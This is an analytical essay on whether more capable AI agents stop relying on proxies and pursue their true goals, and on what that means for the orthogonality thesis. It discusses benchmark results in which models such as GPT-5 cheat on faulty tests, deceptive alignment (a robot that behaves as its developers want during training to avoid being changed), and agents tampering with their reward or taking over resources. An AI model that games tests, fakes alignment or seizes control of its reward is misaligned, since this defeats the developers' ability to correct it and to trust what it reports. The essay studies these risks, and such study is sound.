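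Results got better in the comparisons that improved only the evaluator, but improving only the agent had mixed effects. A better agent barely changed the gap between goal and proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it lowered the true reward under about half of Pan and colleagues' scoring rules. Song and colleagues' measurements of models judging themselves come closest to the case of an agent whose judgment improves along with its other abilities. In those measurements, the relative gain grew with computing power in mathematics, but not on every kind of task.

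*SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench* each gave different models the same tasks, so the models' scores can be compared. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps on *SpecBench*, while Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models usually cheated more on *ImpossibleBench*. These results are compatible, because *SpecBench* measures how much of a possible task a model completes and *ImpossibleBench* measures what a model does when the task is impossible. But the models came from several developers, who trained them differently, so neither result shows how much of the difference between models comes from capability and how much from training.

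The controlled comparisons involve the weakest systems. Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and the language models in the others had at most 72 billion parameters. The most capable models appear only in studies where they were also trained differently from the weaker models, or in studies with no weaker model to compare them with.

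## Would a more capable agent give up its proxy for the goal?

Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to follow the specification and leave the faulty tests alone, but on many tasks it still found ways to pass the tests. An agent that can pursue a goal more directly may have no reason to, depending on what it values.

### When is it worth checking?

Suppose a museum has to choose between two paintings, a genuine work by a famous artist that is worth 100 to the museum and a forgery that is worth nothing. The curator's judgment is the proxy. The curator picks the genuine painting 70 per cent of the time, so relying on that judgment is worth 70 on average. A computer analysis of the brushstrokes would always find the genuine painting, but it would cost 40 and leave the museum with 60, so the museum should trust the curator.

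If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost of the analysis falls from 40 to 4, which leaves the museum with 96. The museum then gives up its proxy, because it wanted the genuine painting all along. In general, exact evaluation is worth buying when it costs less than (1 − p)V, where p is the probability that the proxy is right and V is how much more the right choice is worth than the wrong one. Here that threshold is 30.

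Now suppose an interior designer wants whichever painting looks more authentic to the curator. The analysis is worth nothing to her because it can't change which painting she prefers. Before computing became cheaper, she and the museum would have bought the same painting, and someone who saw only their purchases could not have told that they valued different things.

Greater capability won't always lead the museum to drop its proxy either. If the curator's accuracy rises to 97 per cent, the analysis is worth only 3, and at a price of 4 the museum should go back to trusting the curator. The museum can also check only some paintings. Suppose the curator is right about 90 per cent of landscapes and 50 per cent of portraits, and the museum buys equal numbers of each. The analysis is then worth 50 for a portrait, so the museum should pay for it even at the original price of 40. Analysing only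 the portraits raises the museum's average from 70 to 75.

If a goal cannot be checked at any level of capability, no agent can get an exact evaluation of it. An agent that values the goal would still give up resources for a better proxy. A method that was right 90 per cent of the time would be worth up to 20 to the museum, provided the museum had some evidence of the method's accuracy, perhaps from testing it on paintings with a documented history.

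### Why training may produce an agent that values its proxy

Developers who train an AI system choose an objective and let a training process search for a program that scores well on it. That program might itself search for plans and judge them by its own objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a program a mesa-optimizer and asks when its objective would match the developers'.

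Training usually selects programs for their behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The developers reward the agent for light. An agent that values light and an agent that values pressing the button will both press as often as they can, so they get the same score. The training data contain a clue, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but a process that only compares behaviour can't use it to choose between the two agents.

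Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training may favour a proxy because it saves the agent time. An agent that cares directly about the developers' objective has to work out how each option would affect that objective. An agent with a good proxy already built in by training can skip that step and spend the time comparing more plans.

For example, suppose an agent's plans vary in value as the foundation's research proposals did, and evaluating a plan exactly takes ten times as long as scoring it with a proxy whose errors vary as much as the values. In the time available, the agent can evaluate 10 plans exactly or score 100. The best of 10 plans is worth 1.54 on average, while the plan with the highest score out of 100 is worth 1.77. Training that rewards results would therefore favor an agent that uses the proxy. With ten times as much computing, the agent can evaluate 100 plans exactly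 or score 1,000, and exact evaluation then finds a better plan on average, worth 2.51 compared with 2.29.

More computing power can remove the advantage that a proxy had in training. This changes which agents further training would favour, but it doesn't give an agent that already values the proxy a reason to switch to the goal. Developers who stop training too early, or who penalize slow programs, may be left with an agent that still has the objective it learned when computing power was scarce.

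A training bias toward simple programs can have a similar effect. Many objectives fit the training data about equally well, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that several of them will usually be simpler to describe than the one the developers intended. Training with this bias would tend to find one of those simpler objectives.

Some of these agents behave well only because they are mistaken. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the room because it believes this destroys the dirt. If it learns that the dirt only moves somewhere else, it stops cleaning. The more accurate world model makes the robot better at pursuing its own objective, so it no longer does what its developers wanted.

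### Evolution and inclusive fitness

Biological evolution is the best-known example of a selection process that produced agents with goals of their own, though evolution itself isn't an agent and has no goals. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Animals mostly pursue proxies for this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a berry because it tastes bitter. The taste is a proxy for the danger of poison, so the animal can respond to the danger without being killed by it.

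Calculating fitness directly would have been very slow. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also had no way to learn that genes existed.

People have worked out what natural selection favours, but few have made it their goal, and many use contraception. So an agent can come to understand the process that shaped it and still value the proxies that process gave it.

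The comparison with AI is less clear. Human drives evolved long before anyone had the concept of a gene, so evolution could not have used that concept to make people aim at spreading their genes. Developers, however, can train a system that already has a concept of what they want.

### Internalizing an objective or modelling it

With enough varied training, a system probably has to represent the developers' objective somewhere to keep improving. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In internalization, training adjusts the agent's own objective until it matches the intended one. In modelling, the agent learns what the developers want as a fact about the world, much as people learned about natural selection.

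If the agent learns the objective as a fact, training might change its values to refer to this part of its world model, so that it aims at what the developers want, as best it currently understands that. Or the agent might keep its old objective and use its knowledge to score well, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

They illustrate this with a robot in a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and the developers can change its objective only after the first or second. If it goes to B on the first trip, they will change its objective and it will go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, they will leave it alone and it can reach B on the other three. The interior designer would behave similarly with a client who had every painting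 tested, paying for the brushstroke analysis for as long as she expected the client to check.

This requires an agent that cares about what happens after its next update, knows roughly what training selects for, and expects the threat of being changed to end. Hubinger and colleagues think such an agent might learn the intended objective faster than training can instil it, because the agent can learn from everything it reads or sees, while training makes only a small correction after each mistake. Once the agent makes no visible mistakes, training has little left to correct, and the agent's objective may stay as it is.

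Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Watching for chances to act on a hidden objective takes time away from an agent's task, and an agent that has internalized the right objective doesn't have to spend time working out what it is. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how large these effects are and call their work speculative.

When nobody can fully specify a goal, an objective that refers to the agent's world model has an advantage over one that is fully internalized. An agent with a fully internalized objective has no incentive to change it when it learns more about what the developers want, so even a slight error in the objective persists. An agent that aims at whatever the developers turn out to want has the same reason as the museum to spend resources on better evidence.

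### Does understanding a goal make an agent care about it?

Many people think a superintelligent agent would not make such mistakes, because an agent clever enough to be dangerous would know that people who ask for happiness don't want to be drugged. Richard Loosemore, a critic of the standard arguments for AI risk, defends a similar view in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). He gives the example of programmers who train a system on harder and harder instructions, from stacking blocks to writing a sonnet. If the system has understood what they meant every time, it seems very unlikely to interpret a later instruction in an absurdly literal way.

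The usual reply is that the agent would understand what its designers meant, but would act on that knowledge only if it already cared about what they meant. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* cites the slogan for this argument, "the genie knows but doesn't care". What the agent acts on depends on how its designers built it, and they did that before it understood much, when they couldn't state their own wishes precisely. A later, far more intelligent version may work out exactly what they should have written, but this only adds a fact to its world model. The designers could instruct the agent to adopt their real wishes once it understands them, but they would have to give it criteria for recognizing those wishes, and if the criteria were slightly wrong, it would adopt something else.

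The reply shows that understanding isn't enough, since the interior designer could understand the brushstroke analysis perfectly and still buy the forgery. But it doesn't show that caring is hard to produce. The point about timing applies best to goals that programmers write by hand before the system has learned anything. Developers of language models first train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and only later train it to behave as they want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that such a model has to understand concepts like honesty at a very early stage, and that this may affect what it ends up valuing.

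John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, examines this possibility in *Alignment By Default*. He first distinguishes containing a concept from making it easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but no single part of it stands for "tree". Neural networks trained on pictures often have such a part, which may be one artificial neuron or a simple combination of a few. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters at a distance. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no difference to someone across the field, so a system with limited memory benefits from ignoring it.

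Wentworth gives a 70 per cent chance that systems trained for prediction will also learn a simple representation of human values. If they do, developers can train a second system with access to the first and to data about what people want. The data will be only a proxy for human values, because people make mistakes and leave things out. But the first system's representation of those values might predict the data well enough that the second system learns to use it. Wentworth describes this as using real values as a proxy for the proxy data.

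For this to work, the data have to be good enough to lead the system to human values but poor enough that it doesn't learn how people really produced the data, including their mistakes. He puts the chance of success at this stage at 10 to 20 per cent, and at about 10 per cent overall. He adds that there may be no level of data quality that works. These figures are his judgments, not measurements. His argument suggests that capability has opposite effects at the two stages. A stronger learner is more likely to form a clear concept of what people value, but also more likely to notice that predicting the raters, mistakes included, earns a higher score.

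Thorstad is more optimistic in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He discusses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and explained why. He also describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

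A model's answer to a hypothetical question is better evidence of what it understands than of what it would do. An agent that understood what its designers wanted but didn't care about it would have good reason to give the same answer. The results from *ImpossibleBench* are more informative because the models had to act. Stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of puzzles. This supports Thorstad, since a clearer statement of what people wanted changed what the model did. But even the looser instructions described the intended program, and a model as capable as GPT-5 could presumably have worked out that nobody wanted it to cheat.

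Writers also disagree about how much of the intended goal an agent has to care about. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that partly humanlike values may do people no good, because a much smarter agent will have far more options and people will flourish only if the outcome it most prefers includes flourishing people. Thorstad compares artificial agents to people who have several goals. He would like more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His comparison holds if the agent's other values still affect its choices in situations unlike those it trained on. If those values were rough proxies that worked only in familiar situations, more options could make them useless.

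### When the evidence fits both the goal and the signal

An agent might also want to learn its designers' goal and settle on the wrong one. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent meant to put an apricot on a plate. A human observer presses a button whenever she sees an apricot there, which rewards the agent. As long as the observer makes no mistakes, "put an apricot on the plate" and "get the button pressed" fit the agent's experience equally well.

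Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can rule out the second interpretation. The agent learns what pleases its designers only through rewards, so it can always suppose that sending the reward was what pleased them. This agent is trying to find out what the reward signal is about, whereas the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box begins with the known goal of maximizing the signal.

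The agent could experiment by pressing the button itself while the plate is empty. Suppose the observer misses one apricot in ten, so an honest agent averages 0.9 per round, and there are 1,000 rounds left. If the reward depends on the button, the agent can collect 1 in every remaining round, a gain of 100. If the reward depends on the apricot, the agent loses 0.9 by wasting one round. The experiment is worthwhile if the agent gives the button hypothesis a probability of more than about 0.9 per cent. Since the button does send the reward, the result will favour that hypothesis.

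In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses the six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no large initial bias towards the intended goal and against the signal.
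- It can test which of the two is right, and the test looks cheap on either hypothesis.
- If nobody can find a theoretical argument that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably achieve it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win.

The first four are about whether the agent would try to take control of its reward, and the last two are about whether it would succeed when people tried to stop it.

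Cohen accepts that each assumption can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards will probably conclude that the goal is to win at chess, because a hypothesis about memory cells in a computer is much more complicated. An agent that cares only about the near future may decide that the experiment is not worthwhile. With two rounds left, the agent with the apricot would find it worthwhile only if it gave the button hypothesis a probability of more than 82 per cent. An agent that stops learning after training can't run the experiment at all. But Cohen expects developers to want agents that act in the real world, plan far ahead and keep learning, so he doubts that they will often avoid the problem by accident.

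Critics dispute the premise that a capable agent would be trying to get reward. They argue that training uses reward to change the agent, and that the resulting agent may value something else. An agent rewarded for winning at chess may want to win rather than to get the reward. They add that people don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can't do well without working out what produces reward in each game and then pursuing it. An agent that succeeds in many different environments must therefore be able to aim at reward deliberately, and he sees no reason why it would do so only in games. He also argues that people are a poor guide to an agent trained by reward alone, because many human desires are innate rather than learned from reward.

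His reply shows that a capable agent must be able to treat reward as evidence of success, but not that the agent would value that evidence for its own sake. A student can use exam marks to find out what a teacher wants and still see no point in altering them, because an altered mark is no longer evidence about the work. An agent that values the apricot would regard a reward it had sent itself in the same way. The argument is much stronger for an agent whose design defines success as the total of the rewards it receives, because a forged reward adds to that total like any other.

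Many trained agents fall between these cases. As *Reward Function Design* explains, an agent that plans ahead often judges a plan by a learned estimate of future reward, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. Training makes the estimate roughly right in familiar situations. A plan to take over the button would be new, so its estimated reward might be far too low or far too high. If it were too low, the agent would leave the button alone, but it would still be acting on an estimate, which could also be wrong about apricots.

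## What does the answer mean for the orthogonality thesis?

An agent may want apricots on plates but always act on an estimate of how many there are. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have stated it in several ways, and whether it covers this agent depends on the wording. The differences matter most for goals that nobody can check.

### How the versions differ

Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent can want something pointless. His "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that for an agent to have a goal, the goal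 may need to be integrated with its decisions, but this doesn't require the agent to be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, which is roughly a true statement that this version could not prove. Every time the agent improves, its target becomes a new statement. Armstrong also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with any other goal.

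Armstrong's condition of "feasible complexity" is about how hard it is for the agent to know what its goal is, so a goal can meet it even if the agent can't tell whether it has achieved the goal. "This machine never stops" passes easily because it is only four words long. But some of Armstrong's arguments cover less than his thesis does. In one, he pairs a goal with a reward signal and gives the signal to an ideal agent such as AIXI. This works for any "measurable" goal. In another, he builds an agent from two programs, one of which punishes the other when it fails to make progress towards the goal. He applies this to goals that are easy to measure, or "easily checkable" in the online draft, *General purpose intelligence*. For goals that nobody can measure, he has to rely on his other arguments.

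Yudkowsky includes the difficulty of the goal in the thesis, with the slogan that agents are "as tractable as their goals". His weak form is that since making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants to. His strong form adds that this agent needs no strange or inefficient design, and that its only difficulty is working out which policies lead to many paperclips. He uses "tractable" more loosely than is usual in complexity theory, to mean roughly that someone could work out how to do well at the goal.

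### Would you know what to do if someone paid you?

Yudkowsky tests whether a goal is tractable by imagining that powerful aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. Most people would know to start by buying wire and building factories, and to keep themselves fed while they worked. If people could do this for money, he argues, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do it at least as well. The test also applies to a "superintelligent version of you", so a goal doesn't fail just because it is too hard for humans.

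An agent that tries to make the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero will fail. The hash has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible values. If each of the 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe had tried a different state, the chance of ever getting zero would be about one in 10³⁴, assuming the hash behaves like a random number. Computing the hash would also change the state that the agent was trying to measure. Money doesn't help with any of this, or with making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is Yudkowsky's example of a goal that contradicts itself.

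The test needs care when a goal is uncheckable, because a person paid to pursue the goal can learn from the payments. Suppose the aliens knew exactly what makes a life good and paid promptly for every improvement. The person could then try things and see which ones earned money, but an agent that wanted people to have good lives would get no such feedback. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests imagining instead that the payment arrives in the far future, perhaps in another universe. The person then has to rely on the same evidence as the agent.

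### If the gap closes, and if it doesn't

Few goals are as hopeless as the hash, so it helps to measure how well an agent can do. Let

s = (U(agent) − U(blind)) / (U(best) − U(blind)),

where U(agent) is the value the agent achieves on average, U(blind) is what it would achieve by choosing without any information about the goal, and U(best) is the value of the best option. The foundation whose reviewer's errors varied as much as the proposals' true values had an s of 71 per cent. When it used the program with rare enormous glitches to pick from 10,000 proposals, s was below 1 per cent.

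If capability closes the gap, s approaches 100 per cent for every goal as the agent improves. Someone in the Stone Age who wanted to stand under as many total solar eclipses as possible could do almost nothing to achieve this, but a modern astronomer can look up the eclipses' paths for centuries ahead. The thesis then covers more goals for superintelligent agents than for simple ones. Calling intelligence and goals independent would still be slightly misleading, because learning that an agent was dim would rule out many goals that it could otherwise have pursued well.

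If the gap doesn't close, s, the share of the possible benefit that an agent gets, has a ceiling below 100 per cent for some goals. A ceiling of 70 per cent matters little to the thesis, because an agent that reaches it is pursuing its goal quite well. But if the ceiling is close to zero, no agent pursues the goal competently, however intelligent it is. So the thesis, read as a claim about competent agents, holds only for goals that an agent can estimate well enough to tell better options from worse ones, which is a much weaker condition than being able to check them.

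Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is compatible with either answer, because it only compares an agent that wants a goal for its own sake with one that is paid to pursue it. If nobody could make the hash equal zero for money, an agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no worse than a paid one, but neither would do better than chance.

| Goal | Bostrom: can a highly intelligent agent have it? | Armstrong: is it simple enough? | Yudkowsky: could a superintelligent person pursue it for pay? |
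|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest delivery plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, though perhaps without proof that it is the cheapest |
| A machine that never stops | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can choose the program |
| Good lives in a million years | Yes | Only if "good" is | As far as they can foresee their effects |
| A good life | Yes, if it guides decisions | Unclear | In clear cases |

The answers for the machine depend on what the agent can control. If it can write the program, it can write a loop with no exit. If it has to choose between existing machines, it can often make a good guess about which ones will run forever, as with Antihydra, a six-state machine that almost certainly does. If someone else has already chosen the program, the agent may only be able to keep the power on. No version of the thesis implies that an agent can be good at changing something it has no influence over.

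It is harder to tell whether the good life meets Armstrong's condition. The
agent must be able to look up its goal in a reasonable time, but there may be no finished description to look up. An agent could hold this goal as a collection of examples and a habit of reconsidering them, as many people do. It would then pursue the goal well only where the examples agree.

### Can an agent have a goal that it pursues badly?

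In a footnote, Armstrong informally defines an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, ice cream is among its goals. By this definition, many uncheckable goals don't count as goals. A charity that wants distant generations to live well, but always ends up with a large endowment, would have the goal of a large endowment.

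This seems too strict. Thomas Hobbes tried for more than twenty years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. Hobbes never achieved this from any starting position, but he plainly wanted to. In another footnote, Armstrong himself accepts that goals can be logically impossible. An agent could want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A, then B". It would soon realize that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

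A commenter on *The Obliqueness Thesis* makes the same point about people, who often want things they can't achieve and sometimes look for ways to achieve them. Taylor replies that she is concerned with goals an agent can't understand, such as mathematical beauty, which an animal that can't do mathematics won't value. The commenter accepts this. An agent may have a goal without knowing how to achieve it, but only if it understands the goal.

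If having a goal only requires understanding it and letting it guide decisions, the orthogonality thesis covers most uncheckable goals, but it is less informative about what agents with those goals would achieve. Such agents could still be dangerous. An agent that wanted the hash to be zero might see a tiny chance of finding a flaw in the hash function and take over as many computers as it could to look for one. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to gather resources and improve their own abilities. An agent can be good at both while making no progress on its final goal.

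Even a modest goal can leave an agent with enough doubt to keep testing whether it has succeeded. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to test repeatedly whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specifications. Suppose each test halves the chance of an unnoticed mistake. Ten tests reduce that chance to about a thousandth of its original value, but an eleventh still helps a little. If the agent loses nothing by using resources and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

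### Does the residue favour kindness or paperclips?

If there are goals that no agent can pursue competently, the usual examples suggest that they are mostly good ones. Paperclips are easy to count, whereas kindness involves other people's experiences, their distant futures and disputed questions about what is good for them. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach than one with humanlike values.

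In the discussion of Yudkowsky's article, Paul Christiano says that if the orthogonality thesis fails, he expects it to fail for human values sooner than for paperclips. One reason is that an advanced system might have to keep retraining parts of itself, and it might be able to supervise that retraining only for goals defined by its own sensor data. Another is that complicated goals may take slightly more work to pursue, because every part of a large system has to reflect them. He thinks most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad for people.

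Christiano also estimates how much a small handicap would matter. Suppose two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two above or below the average. A project that is 5 per cent less efficient then still has about a 48 per cent chance of winning. He calls such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. The calculation is much less reassuring if a goal is so hard to estimate that the handicap is 90 per cent.

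But how hard a goal is doesn't depend on whether it is kind or cruel. Preventing children from dying of malaria is a kind goal, and it is easier to check because people can count deaths. An agent that wanted to disgrace its enemies in the eyes of distant generations would face most of the difficulties of a charity that wanted to help those generations. Even the paperclip agent would have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and it could never count the ones beyond its cosmic horizon.

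The residue therefore favours goals with countable results that arrive soon. It counts against benevolence only to the extent that benevolence can't be broken down into such results. This may also tempt developers to give a system only the countable part of a benevolent goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the system can then end up driving everything omitted to its minimum.

### Would reflection make an agent drop the goal?

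A goal might also disappear because the agent thinks about it and decides to want something else. Yudkowsky argues against this by imagining a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he expects it to lead to murders, which he opposes under his current values. An agent that wants paperclips would refuse to become kind for the same reason. Reflective stability is this tendency of an agent to keep its goals when it considers changing them.

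An agent with a goal it cannot check can do better by keeping that goal than by adopting the proxy in its place. Suppose the trustees of a charity want distant generations to live well, and currently build schools for that purpose. Rewriting the charter so that the charity exists simply to build schools would save research costs worth 1 unit of good. But if the research has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a better use for the money, worth 50 units, then keeping the original goal is worth 5 units in expectation. That is more than the 1 unit saved, so the trustees should leave the charter alone.

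If no research could ever change what the trustees did, keeping the original goal would be worth nothing and they should rewrite the charter. Bostrom accepts that an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will affect a decision. Reflective stability therefore protects an uncheckable goal only as long as the agent expects that some future evidence or argument might bear on it. An agent that was certain it could never influence the hash would lose nothing by its own standards if it forgot about the hash.

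The agent would also have little reason to prefer one replacement to another, so outside pressure might determine which one it adopts. Bostrom notes that an agent may change its goals to win other agents' trust, for example by adopting the final goal of keeping its promises and letting others verify the change. Other agents can more easily trust an agent when they can see the results of its goal, which is another pressure towards countable goals.

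An agent that wants to keep its goal also has to pass it on to later versions of itself. This is easy when the goal is a short formula, because the agent can copy "this machine never stops" without knowing whether it is true. When the goal is stored in the agent's habits of judgment, the agent has to copy those habits accurately, and it can't test the copy by seeing how well the copy achieves the goal. Bostrom suggests that people may let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are.

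Yudkowsky accepts that such problems would count against the thesis. If an agent had special difficulty continuing to want anything except the good of all sapient life, he wouldn't excuse this by calling those other goals intractable. He points to mathematical models of agents that keep their goals when they build successors. All of these models allow a free choice of utility function. As of early 2017, however, the most advanced of them needed computing that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. The models show that stable goals are possible in principle, but no one could run such an agent on a problem of realistic size.

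### Values that shift as the agent improves

Taylor doubts that an agent's goals stay fixed while its beliefs improve. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, the opposite view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

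One of her arguments starts with weak agents, whose preferences will be somewhat inconsistent because maximizing expected utility is usually intractable. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the same drink and less money. A more intelligent agent has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and doing so changes what it wants. This shows that improvement affects how consistent an agent's preferences are, but not that it pushes the agent towards any particular goal, since an agent could consistently want either paperclips or staples.

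Taylor also argues that we can't tell from an agent's choices which part of its outlook is belief and which is value. Suppose one farmer thinks a drought is as likely as not, and cares equally about the harvest in dry and wet years. Another thinks the chance of a drought is 2/3, but cares half as much about the harvest in dry years as in wet ones. For the second farmer, 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1, so both farmers give dry and wet years equal weight when they choose seeds, and they plant the same crops.

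After enough seasons, the farmers will agree about how often droughts happen, but their choices will differ. If they disagreed about something neither could ever observe, such as what happens beyond the cosmic horizon, no evidence would settle the disagreement. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the previous one. It is stronger for goals about things the agent can never observe, because the agent's unexamined assumptions about those things then affect its choices in the same way its values do.

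Taylor adds that intelligent agents adopt new concepts, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate old values into them (the ontological crises that de Blanc described). People who think hard about ethics also tend to revise intuitions that treat similar cases differently. Taylor thinks it is hard to describe such changes as new information about a constant goal, though a defender of the orthogonality thesis could say that these people are discovering what they valued all along.

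If she is right, the gap between goal and proxy could close because the goal changes. Suppose an agent wants as much as possible of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. After learning that phlogiston doesn't exist, the agent might come to want fuel, which it can measure. It would then be very good at achieving its new goal, but no closer to achieving its original one.

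Taylor guesses that values are only about 3 degrees away from complete convergence, though she admits it is unclear what her number measures. One commenter suggests 60 degrees, and thinks the weak thesis survives because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still arrive at any consistent goal that its concepts can describe accurately, given the right path of learning.

### What it costs to keep goals separate

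Keeping an agent's goal separate from its other parts can also take more computation. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren Millidge, 2023) distinguishes being able to design an agent for any goal from being able to give an existing agent a new goal while it runs. Its argument is about the second, which is possible if the agent's world model, planner and goal are separate parts, so that someone can replace the goal without changing the rest.

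A courier who plans every trip from a map can switch from the fastest route to the most scenic one if her employer asks. A courier who has driven the same round for years can work without a map or planning, but her habits won't help her find a scenic route. Many AI systems resemble the second courier. Planning every step from a full world model takes a lot of computing, so developers train systems to go straight from a situation to an action or an estimated value. Some systems don't learn facts that are irrelevant to their training goal.

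According to Millidge, full separation is therefore one end of a trade-off, and we shouldn't expect it by default. An agent ready for any goal has to keep information that might matter to some possible goal, and can't take shortcuts that work for only one. How general advanced systems will be depends on how steep this trade-off is at their level of capability, and Millidge leaves that steepness open.

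An agent that can't check its goal especially needs the resource-intensive design. It expects to replace its proxy when it finds a fault, and its planner treats each replacement as a new goal. If the old proxy shaped its habits and its picture of the world, the agent might recognize the fault and still be slow to act on it. It might not even have kept the facts that would have revealed the fault.

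Readers replied that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, and Millidge agreed that he needed a different name for his subject. One reader added that language models already have a limited version of this flexibility, since they can pursue most goals a human might plausibly have.

### Could a theorem rule out some goals?

Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worries that this reply makes the thesis true but useless. Defenders justify the thesis by claiming only that some agent with each goal could exist, but they may need a stronger claim to draw conclusions from it. He points out that they already exclude circular preferences, such as those of the person with the three drinks, and that researchers might discover further restrictions. He thinks there are probably theorems showing that enough cognitive power limits an agent's goals. He compares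 defending the thesis on the grounds that the space of possible minds is huge to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers.

Yudkowsky replies that the size of the space was never meant to settle the question, and that the argument from Gandhi's pill doesn't support circular preferences. He adds that every conclusion he knows of that depends on the thesis still follows if circular preferences are excluded, because consistent agents could want paperclips.

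Camara's trilemma connects computing power to goals, but not in the way Geraschenko expects. It limits how agents at every level of capability can serve certain goals, without showing that powerful agents stop having those goals. The halting problem likewise limits what an agent can work out without restricting which goals it can have. The theorem Geraschenko has in mind would have to show that becoming more intelligent removes a goal, and no one in this debate has produced one. Christiano still thinks 99 per cent confidence in the orthogonality thesis is far too high, because the only robust argument he sees for it concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and efficient agents might be different.

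### What the defenders need

Armstrong tries to shift the burden of proof by arguing that anyone who denies the thesis must believe in a goal that no efficient agent could have, and that even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve. He finds these claims extraordinary. They are for paperclips, but it is unremarkable to think that a whole society would fail at the hash. His argument works well for goals that people would know how to pursue, which are the goals that pass the payment test.

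He also imagines a human-level AI that has some goal and is connected to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions about the world. The AI could ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best serves its goal. This works only if the oracle can predict the relevant results and the AI can judge them. If the AI wants people to have good lives but doesn't know what makes a life good, it could learn from perfect predictions what people's lives would be like after each action, but not which lives would be good.

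Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent agents that people might build. They might all end up with one of a few goals (convergence), or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have (incompleteness). He thinks his arguments make convergence very unlikely but are weaker against incompleteness. If some goals remain that no agent can pursue well, that is closer to incompleteness, and it gives no reason to expect agents with other goals to agree with one another or with us.

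Yudkowsky uses the thesis to support two claims. The first is that people could build an AI that is not nice and would not decide on its own to become nice. To support this claim, defenders of the thesis need only one harmful goal that an intelligent agent can pursue well, and making as many paperclips as possible is enough. The existence of goals an agent cannot check doesn't weaken this claim.

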